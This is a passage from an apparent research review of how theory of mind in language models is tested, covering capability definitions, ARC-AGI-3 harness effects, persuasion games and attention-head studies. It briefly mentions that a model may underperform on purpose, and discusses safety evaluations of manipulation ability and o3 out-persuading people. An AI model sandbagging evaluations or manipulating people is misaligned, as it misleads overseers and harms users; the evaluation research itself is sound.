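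Grzankowski and colleagues accept that inferring a missing ability from a failure can be informative, but they raise four objections to how people use such arguments. One is that something else may explain the failure better. For example, models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake may come from how it receives the word rather than from an inability to count.

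People also make systematic mistakes about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah took them. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A man dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models have given this answer even when the story said that the mother had died. We don't conclude that people cannot tell Moses from Noah, so perhaps we shouldn't conclude from the riddle that models cannot reason.

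This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a few isolated slips, but it is less convincing as a reply to Ullman. We have plenty of other evidence that people know who built the Ark, whereas the other evidence for GPT-3.5 was its success on the standard stories, and Ullman argued that this success might have come from familiarity with them.

To show that a model has only memorised a type of problem, we need to test it on problems that are new to it, but it isn't clear how new they have to be. Changing the names in a false-belief story is probably not enough. If the problems are too unfamiliar, though, we will hold models to a standard that people don't meet either, since people also do better on problems like ones they have seen.

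The remaining objection is about how narrowly to define the ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they find out they were wrong. A very detailed definition of belief could require this discomfort, so something that never felt it would have no beliefs, while on a very loose definition even a chess computer would have them. We face the same choice when we decide which of a model's departures from human answers should count as evidence that it lacks theory of mind. This seems the most serious of the four objections, because a better test can't remove it. But it doesn't apply to extreme cases. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a "sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors" could be strong evidence against an ability on almost any definition.

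### Failing and not trying

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a definition of capability for models. They think most people in machine learning assume something like the capability claim above, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X in some set of conditions. They object that a model can reliably give right answers by coincidence. If we tell a model to output 57 whatever we ask, and then ask for 23 + 34, it will be right every time without adding the numbers.

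On their definition, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a method of picking tokens, under which it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. They call being directed at X in this sense "trying", but they don't mean that the model must have intentions.

We can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. Its answer should change if we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same if we write "plus" instead of the plus sign. Harding and Sharadin recommend asking many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the answers that fail this check, and counting how many of the rest are right.

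This method can rule out passes as well as failures. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer, that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, whether the bag was opaque or transparent. The answer should have changed, so by this standard the model was not trying to work out Sam's belief in either story. We would have to discard both its success on the original story and its failure on the altered one, leaving little evidence either way.

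A model's defenders could dismiss every failure as a case of not trying. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by having testers choose the check in advance and by distrusting any verdict that rests on a narrow range of attempts. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case its failures are poor evidence of what it can do.

Definitions of this type face a well-known problem called the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. Someone in a coma might stand if they tried, but they can't try, so it seems wrong to say that they can stand. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, considers the objection powerful and offers a new account of why. Harding and Sharadin discuss a version for language models. Suppose that training had made a model so averse to hate speech that no prompt could make it attempt any. We would probably say that it had lost the ability to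 produce hate speech, even if any attempt would have succeeded.

They suggest also requiring that some action by which the model would succeed be practically available to it. For a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to write something that counts as doing it. This seems to give the right answer about the averse model, but absence is still harder to prove than presence. Under their method, a model is incapable if no set of conditions works, and a tester can try only some of those sets.

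### One model, two scores

Harding and Sharadin also think a fair comparison should test each model in the conditions that suit it best, because the same conditions may hold one model back more than another. The ARC Prize Foundation had to decide whether to do this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. The games are unrelated to theory of mind, but they show how much the choice of conditions can matter. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026.

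By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model's score on these games can depend heavily on the software around it.

ARC Prize published more detailed scores for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only its own notes from one request to the next. In the adapted set-up, the software also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories to fit the context window. The table gives the scores in per cent.

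| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The same model's score ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. More reasoning mostly helped in the standard set-up, although a little was worse than none. Extra reasoning made hardly any difference in the adapted set-up.

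The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes this partly to the software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of long histories. The model therefore lost most of what it had worked out while it was still learning each game. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

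Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. The extra memory let the model keep its own conclusions but gave it no information about the games, so it is more natural to say that the adapted set-up revealed an ability than that it supplied one. The 7.8 per cent result was therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could not learn such games, but good evidence that it did not learn them robustly. ARC Prize thinks that a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with only the notes it decides to keep, and deciding what to write down does seem to be part of solving a problem. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software for writing and running its own code, and treated those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

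Comparisons between models are misleading when the set-ups differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of the 99.9 per cent figure to announce an era of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's list of results puts GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent and GPT-6's 99.95 per cent in the same column. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

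In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found the result impressive and was pleased that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, the kind of method he had campaigned for for nearly a decade. But he wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is. A near-perfect score in one set-up proves that the model can do well at these games, but it doesn't show how robust that ability is.

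### Low scores and manipulation

People who work on AI safety often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is harder than showing that it has one. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tried to do this for manipulation. They reasoned that a model needs to understand a victim's point of view to deceive them, so they tested theory of mind in eleven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters.

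In one story, a jar of peanut butter contains a deadly allergen that the label does not mention. Emily puts the jar in her trolley and goes to the checkout. The model has to choose whether she will pay for the jar or refuse to buy it and tell the manager about the recall. The right answer is that she will pay, because she doesn't know about the allergen. In other stories, people buy a product whose dangers the company has hidden. The score is the probability the model gives to the letter of the right answer, divided by the total probability it gives to A and B, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows average scores for four of the models after their makers had trained them to follow instructions.

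| Model | Baseline questions | Hidden facts | Deceived customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

We would expect models that guessed at random to score about 0.5, well above these scores. The models may have based their answers on the true state of the jar, which is the mistake that false-belief tasks are meant to detect. But they may also have been biased towards the more responsible choice. The extra training lowered Llama 3's score on hidden facts from 0.34 to 0.22, which fits the second explanation, although 0.34 was already well below chance.

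A different question would have helped decide between them. The peanut butter story comes from SimpleToM, a set of tests that also covers whether models understand what a character knows. Aoshima and Akiyama cite its main finding, that models may grasp someone's mental state but still fail to predict what that person will do. Yet they used only the questions about what people will do, on which a model that understood Emily's ignorance was most likely to fail.

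The baseline questions don't settle this either, because they come from another set of stories. One asks which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning, and the choices are a hospital supply closet and a cardboard box. Only one of these is a room, so a model could answer without reading the story. A closer control would keep Emily and the jar but replace the allergen with a prize hidden under the lid, so that neither choice was more responsible.

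Aoshima and Akiyama also gave the models no examples, no chance to reason and none of the formatting used in their training. This made it easier to compare versions with and without the extra training, which was one of the study's aims, but it was not a good way to measure the most that any of the models could do.

In discussing their results, they write that "it cannot be concluded" that the models have the abilities needed for manipulation. That is correct, but by the end of the paper they suggest that the models lack those abilities, which is a much stronger claim. They limit it to the models they tested, and expect that larger or later ones may do better. Even so, they tested only whether models could predict the victim's behaviour, because they found no suitable questions about the deceiver's. A model might also manipulate people with phrases it has learned are effective, without working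 out what anyone believes.

### What a good negative result needs

Aoshima and Akiyama's data would strongly support the narrower conclusion that Llama 3 8B tends to predict that people will act on facts they do not know when it has to answer at once with a single letter and has seen no examples. Because this claim is specific about the model, the conditions and the mistake, another researcher could check it in an afternoon. Narrow claims can also be useful. If a shop's chatbot lets customers choose only from a fixed list of questions, there are few enough suitable conditions to test them all. We can then show that the chatbot never does a particular thing in that shop, even if we don't know what the model behind it could do elsewhere.

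A negative result also needs evidence that the test can be passed in the same format. Trott and colleagues provided this by giving their passages to people, most of whom answered correctly. Otherwise, we might count a model's answer as a failure when the question has no clear answer, as de Haan and colleagues may have done with the flower on the suitcase. The evidence is stronger if the model also answers other questions correctly in the same format, because people's success doesn't show that the format suits a model.

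Those other questions should be as close as possible to the ones that the model fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this for models that handle both images and text. It compares three probabilities of success on a task: with no help, with correct answers to all the steps that the task depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps. The version with correct answers is

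P(success on the task | do(prerequisites supplied))

where "do" again means that the tester intervenes. If the model succeeds only with this help, its problem lies in the earlier steps. If it still fails, it probably can't do the task itself, at least in that format. Pi and colleagues did something similar when they told GPT-4 that Anna recognised the mislabelled ice cream. It then usually succeeded, so its main problem was not in working out what Anna liked. Supplying wrong answers shows whether the model relies on what it is given, or can notice that something is amiss.

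Finally, the testers have to use several formats. In the example above, a 30 per cent chance of an obstacle in the format meant that no number of failures in that one format could bring the probability of theory of mind below 23 per cent. If two other formats each have an independent 30 per cent chance of an obstacle, the chance that a model with theory of mind would fail in all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Failure in all three therefore lowers the probability that the model has theory of mind from 50 to about 3 per cent. This makes sixty questions spread over three very different formats much better than 2,000 in one. The formats could differ in whether the model completes a sentence or answers a question, whether it sees examples and how long it can reason.

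Testers can also train the model briefly on the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if the model passes after very little training, it probably had the ability already, and that the amount of training needed could measure how hard the ability was to elicit. With more training, the model may just learn the test, as Lu and colleagues' small models seem to have done, so testers should set a limit on training before they start. It also helps if some of the people choosing prompts expect the model to pass, since they will look harder for a prompt that works.

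## Tests that check consistency and use

A model can pass a test of forty stories about moved objects by using the same trick on each one. To rule this out, some researchers ask several questions whose answers should be consistent with each other, and others check whether a model uses what it has inferred about people. Passing such a test is better evidence of theory of mind, but these tests also require other skills, which can make a failure harder to interpret.

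### Fruit in boxes and films at a festival

Muchovej and colleagues, who define theory of mind as a causal theory, wrote two sets of stories with the same structure. In one set, John is in a room with a closed box within reach and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. John cannot see inside them but has a belief about what each one holds. In the other set, Alex is at a foreign film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and Alex has a belief about each. John may like both kinds of fruit or only one, and the same is true of Alex and the two kinds of film.

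Each world combines 9 pairs of beliefs, 3 sets of tastes and 9 pairs of facts, which makes 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 combinations. Every combination in one world has a counterpart in the other. The facts should not affect what John or Alex does, because neither of them knows the facts.

In November 2024, the researchers gave all the combinations to GPT-4o and recorded the probability of each choice. They compared the results with those of a program that makes the choice they think people would expect from John or Alex. The program picks the easy option (the box or the earlier film) unless he thinks the easy option offers only what he dislikes and the other option offers something he likes. It therefore picks the other option in 36 of the 243 combinations.

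The first two rows of the table come from a draft by Muchovej and colleagues, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agreed with the program | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o chose the easy option | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| It chose the costly option when the program did | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| It chose the costly option when the program did not | 29 of 207 | 97 of 207 |

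The 87.2 per cent agreement is only slightly above the 85 per cent that a model would have reached by always choosing the box. The third row is better evidence. When Alex's beliefs and tastes favoured the later film, GPT-4o always chose it, whatever the films really were, so it was not just answering from the facts. Whenever GPT-4o and the program disagreed about films, GPT-4o chose the later film and the program chose the earlier one.

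The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. They expected a correlation close to 1 if the same theory had produced both. For actions, it was only 0.48. They also asked GPT-4o to infer what John or Alex believed or liked from what he did. The correlation between the worlds was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both together. They concluded that GPT-4o had no abstract theory it could apply to both fruit and films.

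GPT-4o might still have had a separate theory for each world. To test this, the researchers took the mental states it had inferred from an action, put them back into the original question and checked whether it now predicted that action. For example, if GPT-4o infers from John's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges and expects to find only oranges in the box, it should predict that someone with the same belief and preference will walk to the basket.

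| What GPT-4o inferred | Reproduced the action, fruit | Reproduced the action, films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The researchers asked about each of the two actions equally often, so mental states chosen without regard to the action would have reproduced it about half the time. GPT-4o did little better than that when it inferred John's desires, but much better with films. A stricter check required the inferences to follow Bayes's rule. The correlation was 0.57 for desires in the film world and almost zero for beliefs.

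The researchers have changed how they describe these results. An early version, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), called the agreement in the film world "striking". The latest, from February 2026, counts it as a failure, because a consistent theory should reproduce nearly every action. It also says that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 88.9 per cent.

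### What else differed between the worlds

The comparison between fruit and films is fair only if no difference between the two worlds should matter, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

John wants a single piece of fruit, so if he dislikes oranges he can take an apple from a box that holds both. But Alex cannot watch only the action in an action romance, so if he dislikes romance he may be sensible to wait for a pure action film. This could account for at most 18 of the 97 times that GPT-4o chose the later film and the program did not.

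The inconveniences also differ. Waiting an extra 85 minutes may sound worse than walking fifty steps, but someone at a festival may have plenty to do in the meantime, and five minutes may not be long enough to reach a screening. Two people with the same theory of mind could disagree about whether to wait. GPT-4o's totals for the two actions also limit how high the correlation between them could have been. Even if GPT-4o had been certain of every answer and had chosen the later film in every combination where it chose the basket, which is the most agreement its totals allow, the correlation would have been only about 0.54. The actual figure of 0.48 may therefore mostly reflect GPT-4o's tendency to make Alex wait.

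The wording differed too. In the prompts printed in the early version, Muchovej and colleagues asked which container John "would" take fruit from, but which screening Alex "should" go to. Bloom and German thought children might confuse these two questions. The researchers may have changed the prompts later, but the early version and the draft give the same figures for how often inferred mental states reproduced Alex's choice, so those answers probably came from the same prompts.

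The low correlation for desires could also arise because the same theory gives different answers when assumptions about people's tastes differ. Suppose John takes fruit from a box that he thinks holds both apples and oranges. His choice doesn't show which he likes, so we have to rely on what we already assumed about people's tastes. Most people like both fruits, but many dislike romance films.

None of this explains the inconsistency within the fruit world, which seems to be the best evidence against GPT-4o. But that evidence is limited, because the 55.6 per cent for beliefs and desires together is probably only 10 out of 18 questions. The researchers also admit that their method overestimates the probability of words that the model writes as several tokens, such as "dislikes", though they doubt this affected the results much.

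The researchers could have settled much of this by giving both sets of questions to people, but they report no human answers. They also tested only one model, which newer ones have since replaced. They expected other models to perform similarly, because language models have struggled to recover causal models from patterns in data, but accepted that a later language model might develop a theory of mind. They couldn't test Claude 3.5 because their method needs the probabilities of individual tokens. When those aren't available, a tester could ask each question many times and count the answers.

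Using two worlds makes memorisation a much less likely explanation of success, because a model that had memorised false-belief stories would have no stored answer to most of these combinations. If a newer model gave matching answers in both worlds, and its inferences reproduced the actions, its success would be hard to explain by familiarity with the Sally-Anne story.

### Harder stories and stricter marking

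Another way to prevent memorised answers is to write new stories for each model. ExploreToM is a program that generates stories and searches for ones that a given model gets wrong. According to The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows*, researchers at Meta and two American universities found that even GPT-4o and Llama had trouble with them. Using new stories removes the worry that a model has seen the test, but selecting the ones it fails makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of all possible stories correctly. A program that tries 10,000 of them and keeps only the failures will produce a test of about 500 stories on which the model scores zero. This shows that the model is not robust, but not how often it fails on ordinary stories. Some of the failures will also be chance errors, which the model might not repeat.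 Testers should therefore run the selected stories again, and give them to people and to models not used in the selection.

In *FANTOM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) asked several kinds of question about the same event and gave credit only if all the answers were right. In one of their 256 conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells the others about her new dog. The questions include what breed Kailey thinks it is, who knows the breed, and whether each person knows it. Graduate students got 87.5 per cent of the sets entirely right. GPT-4, reasoning in writing, got 26.6 per cent in June 2023 and 14.8 per cent in October. A small model the researchers trained on similar conversations got 53.7 per cent.

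This marking detects models that can handle only one form of question, whose isolated successes Kim and colleagues call "illusory" theory of mind. However, a set contains about twelve answers on average, even without the open-ended ones, so small error rates compound, as they do with Kosinski's sixteen answers per task. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would complete only about 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, of the sets. GPT-4's score could therefore come from occasional slips or from a basic confusion about who knows what. The students had fewer chances to slip, because the researchers thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no questions. The score also does not distinguish difficulty in reasoning about beliefs from difficulty in keeping track of a conversation, which may be why adding a solver helped GPT-4o so much on this test.

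### Knowing what Mary knows

In everyday life, we use what we know about people's beliefs to predict what they will do or to judge what they have done, and are rarely asked to state those beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) tests whether language models can do this, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the rows marked "reminded", the prompt included the model's own answer about what the character knew.

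| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, reminded | | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reminded | | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The newest of these models, GPT-5, did worse on the last two questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The reminders gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet no information it hadn't already worked out, but with them it predicted behaviour almost perfectly. So its main problem was probably that it didn't use what it could infer about Mary. Asking it to think step by step helped much less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour has no reason to suspect anything. GPT-4o still reasoned in writing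 that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" this, would keep away.

The stories contain no words such as "sees" or "thinks" that would hint that beliefs matter, so a model cannot pass by reacting to them. But the stories also lack true-belief controls. The main character never knows the important fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100 per cent. A similar bias may explain why the smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 91.8 per cent on what Mary knows, while a version three times its size scored 62.1. The last question is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knew but not given the facts. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, so the ambiguity probably does not fully explain the models' inconsistency.

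### Persuading a bot, and persuading people

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use another party's beliefs and desires to change its mind. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader has all the information about the proposals, and the target has only some of it. The persuader cannot lie but can choose what to reveal. In one example, the target prefers proposal C and wants development to slow down. The persuader can get it to choose A by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. Revealing everything would fail, because the target would then choose B.

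The target was a simple program that accepted whatever it was told and chose rationally. It described its knowledge and preferences only if the persuader asked, but in half of the games the persuader could see this information from the start. The researchers compared 124 people with o1-preview as persuaders, over about 200 games of each kind. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win about 7.5 per cent of the time, and the researchers used 10 per cent as a generous baseline.

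o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games when the target's knowledge and preferences were visible, compared with 22 per cent for people. When they were hidden, people won 29 per cent. o1-preview's win rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and did not reliably beat the baseline. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, but no model did so in more than 23 per cent. o1-preview tended to start by revealing facts, with an average of 2.3 in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

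Rhetoric has no effect on this target, so eloquence cannot explain a persuader's win, though it might in other studies of persuasion. But the game also requires planning and memory, since a persuader may have to track up to seventeen pieces of information. Most people lost, and some never won, although presumably they all had theory of mind.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have this kind of planning ability and language models lack it, but one of their own variations counts against the claim about models. When o1-preview had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80 per cent of 20 games, even with the target's mind hidden. It had the same information as before, but asking was now one of only two options. It could therefore find out what the target wanted and use the answer, but it usually did not ask questions unprompted. A simple hint that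 it might want to ask questions was not enough.

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore and Cooper (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade people as well as the bot. With the bot, o3 again did very well when it could see the target's mental states and no better than chance when it could not. But o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders when people played the target, and when the researchers measured changes in people's real opinions. This advantage was statistically significant when o3 could see what the target believed and wanted. Moore and Cooper suggest that o3 succeeded through rhetoric instead of explicit reasoning about minds. If so, success at influencing people is poor evidence that a model has theory of mind, and a model that fails a game like MindGames may still be able to influence people.

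Newer models may be better at this kind of planning, since GPT-5 outdid people in the 2026 study of persuasion beyond conversation.

### Knowing when to think about minds

Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed a reminder that Mary's knowledge mattered, and o1-preview needed a format that prompted it to ask. Both results fit the argument by Wagner and colleagues that most tests never check whether a model can recognise when beliefs matter or how many levels of belief to consider, because the wording of the question already provides this information.

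They tested this with 100 questions from Hi-ToM and 100 from the conversations about people like Kailey. They asked only how many levels of belief each question required, not for its answer. For example, "What does John think Mary thinks?" requires two. GPT-4o was right 92 per cent of the time on Hi-ToM and 86 per cent on the conversations, or 100 and 92 per cent when it reasoned in writing. When asked for the answers to the Hi-ToM questions, its predecessor, GPT-4, had been right only 59 per cent of the time. GPT-4o counted the levels exactly as well when it saw the questions without the stories, so it could apparently work out the number from the wording, perhaps by counting words like "think".

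The experiment shows that the questions reveal this information, but not whether GPT-4o could have done without it. Testing that requires situations in which nobody mentions beliefs and the model has to notice whether they matter. These situations should expose both a model that never considers what people know, which will make mistakes about Mary, and one that always looks for hidden beliefs, which will see misunderstandings where there are none. o3-mini seemed to make the second error when it reasoned for longer about true-belief stories. Wagner and colleagues note that people have similar problems. They may miss a deception if they think too little about others' motives, or wrongly suspect harm if they look for hidden motives in a cooperative task.

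They recommend both cooperative and competitive tests in which the model interacts with partners who reason to different depths. The first question about Mary and the first version of MindGames could be the start of such a test, if the other person's knowledge made no difference in half of the stories and games. A model that asked every partner what they knew would then waste turns in half of the games.

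The results would still be hard to interpret. If a model fails to ask what its partner wants, it may not have inferred that this mattered, or it may have learned in training that users dislike being questioned. To tell these apart, a tester could let the model ask questions without penalty, or ask it afterwards what other information would have helped.

### Forty-six kinds of task

A model might also do well on all these tests and still have gaps elsewhere, because most of them are about tracking who knows what. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts a much wider range of psychological tests and adds four new ones, for a total of 8,513 items in 46 kinds of task. The items cover emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, belief and non-literal language. Of the 22 models tested, the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both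 from late 2025, scored above 80 per cent.

Scores differed widely between abilities. Models typically scored between 80 and 95 per cent on emotions, desires and non-literal language, but the median on perception was only about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. In one perception task, the model has to work out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. A score below chance suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps describing the scene from the wrong position, but general difficulty with spatial descriptions could also explain it. The models had to answer immediately with a letter, which probably made the task harder. A control question about how the same scene looks from an unoccupied position would help to show whether the errors were related to reasoning about another person's mind.

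A broad test makes it less likely that a single shortcut explains a high score. Average accuracy was mostly between 90 and 100 per cent on the kinds of task that earlier tests had covered, but it varied much more on the new kinds. Models were right about 95 per cent of the time on a task about people with several desires, and about 60 per cent of the time on another desire task, adapted from a test that psychologists use with young children. The older tasks may be easier, or they may be more familiar to the models. Even familiar stories are difficult for some models, as the false-belief results in *CogBattery* showed.

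Tong and colleagues' test may also favour GPT-5.1, which wrote most of the items from examples and instructions and supplied an answer to each. When human annotators disagreed with its answer, an expert revised or discarded the item. This is a sensible way to find bad questions, but it may also have removed some good ones that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong. The effect may be small, because Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that did not write the items, scored about as well.

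None of the 46 tasks requires a model's answers to be consistent with its answers on another task. A tester could combine the two approaches by using the same character throughout. If Mary dislikes surprises, has not looked in the box and thinks her brother has, a model should be able to predict what she will do, explain it afterwards, say how she will feel when she opens the box and decide whether to warn her. A model could still answer each question well by using a separate shortcut, but the shortcuts would also have to produce consistent answers about Mary.

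## Evidence from inside the model

A model that works out what Sally believes and a model that has only learned how such stories end will both answer "basket". With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the computation that produced the answer. The computation-matching standard requires this kind of evidence, which also helps predict which new stories a model will get right.

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, when a model is about to complete "Sally will look in the", one head may bring forward the word "basket" from the start of the story. Researchers test what a head contributes by causal patching. They run the model on two prompts and replace the head's output on one prompt with its output on the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, it depends on information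 that the head carries.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and colleagues used patching to study how Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, answers false-belief questions. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, but Alice would still look for it on Elm Avenue. In the true-belief version, she watches the truck move, so she would look for it on Juniper Lane.

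Each story has a counterpart about a photograph. A photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after it moves, and the model has to give the truck's location in the photograph. A third set of prompts uses Python. A short program makes a list called a, then either copies it (b = a.copy()) or gives the same list a second name (b = a). It then changes an item in a, and the model has to give the item at the same position in b. A copy still holds the old item, much as Alice still has the old address in mind, while a second name for the same list gives the new one.

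In all three tasks, the right answer depends on whether a record is out of date. But when a record goes from up to date to out of date, the answer usually changes too, so the researchers had to separate the two. They did it like this:

1. In one story, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it. The answer is Elm Avenue.
2. In another, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice sees it. The answer is again Elm Avenue.
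3. The researchers put a head's output from the second story into the first.
4. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model should shift towards the truck's current location in the first story, Juniper Lane.

Juniper Lane is the wrong answer in both stories, so the head cannot have caused the shift by copying an answer from one story to the other. The researchers kept Alice equally well informed in both stories and swapped the streets to find the heads that do carry the answer.

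The heads that signalled whether Alice's information was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads belonged to both groups. The researchers then used pairs of stories in which both things changed. If the two groups do separate jobs, each head's effect in these pairs should be roughly the sum of its effects in the other two comparisons. Across all the heads, the correlation between this sum and the actual effect was 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 when only one of the two effects was used. Shuffling the heads within each layer lowered the correlation to 0.45 or less, so the match depends on the individual heads and not just on their layers. Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, gave almost the same result.

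The researchers also tested how the first group affects the second. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between false-belief and true-belief stories, and added or subtracted it just before the layers with most of the answer-fetching heads. As predicted, those heads then drew more on the other location, but the model's final answer switched to it in only 31 per cent of true-belief stories and 5 per cent of false-belief stories. The signal seems to be one of several influences on the answer.

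### Why the photographs matter

The photograph stories are a version of the false-photograph task, which the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Like the Sally-Anne task, it requires someone to follow a story, remember two places and avoid naming the current one, but it involves no one's beliefs. Anything a model or a brain does for the belief story but not for the photograph story may therefore be specific to reasoning about minds. A true-belief control cannot isolate this, because it removes the outdated record along with the false belief.

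In Qwen, the attention heads that signalled an outdated belief were largely the same ones that signalled an outdated photograph or list. The correlation between heads' effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.90 for beliefs and code. The higher correlation with code is surprising because code has no characters, places or plot. It makes it unlikely that the model was just recalling the endings of familiar stories.

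The same heads could still do different things in different tasks. To check, the researchers measured how the outputs of 22 heads differed between outdated and up-to-date records in one task, then added that difference to the same heads' outputs in another task. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the effect of using the difference measured on the second task's own prompts.

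| Source of the signal | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. The shifts were 23.2 and 20.9 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), after subtracting the effect of a random signal of the same size. The other columns show less sharing. The researchers had chosen these heads for their effects in belief stories, so the model may rely partly on other heads for photographs and code.

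In the stories, the outdated answer was always the place mentioned first, so a signal that seemed to mean "out of date" might have meant "the first place". The researchers used Python programs to vary these two properties separately. The heads' outputs followed whether the program made a copy or a second name much more closely than they followed position, and patching still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs.

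### What brain scans show

*Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* reports on brain scans of 462 neurotypical adults who read both kinds of story. Several regions were more active for beliefs than for photographs, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction on each side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Autistic adults showed a similar pattern. Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction depended on what someone believed, but not on whether the belief was true. In contrast, the heads they found in Qwen respond to whether a record is out of date and hardly distinguish a belief from a photograph.

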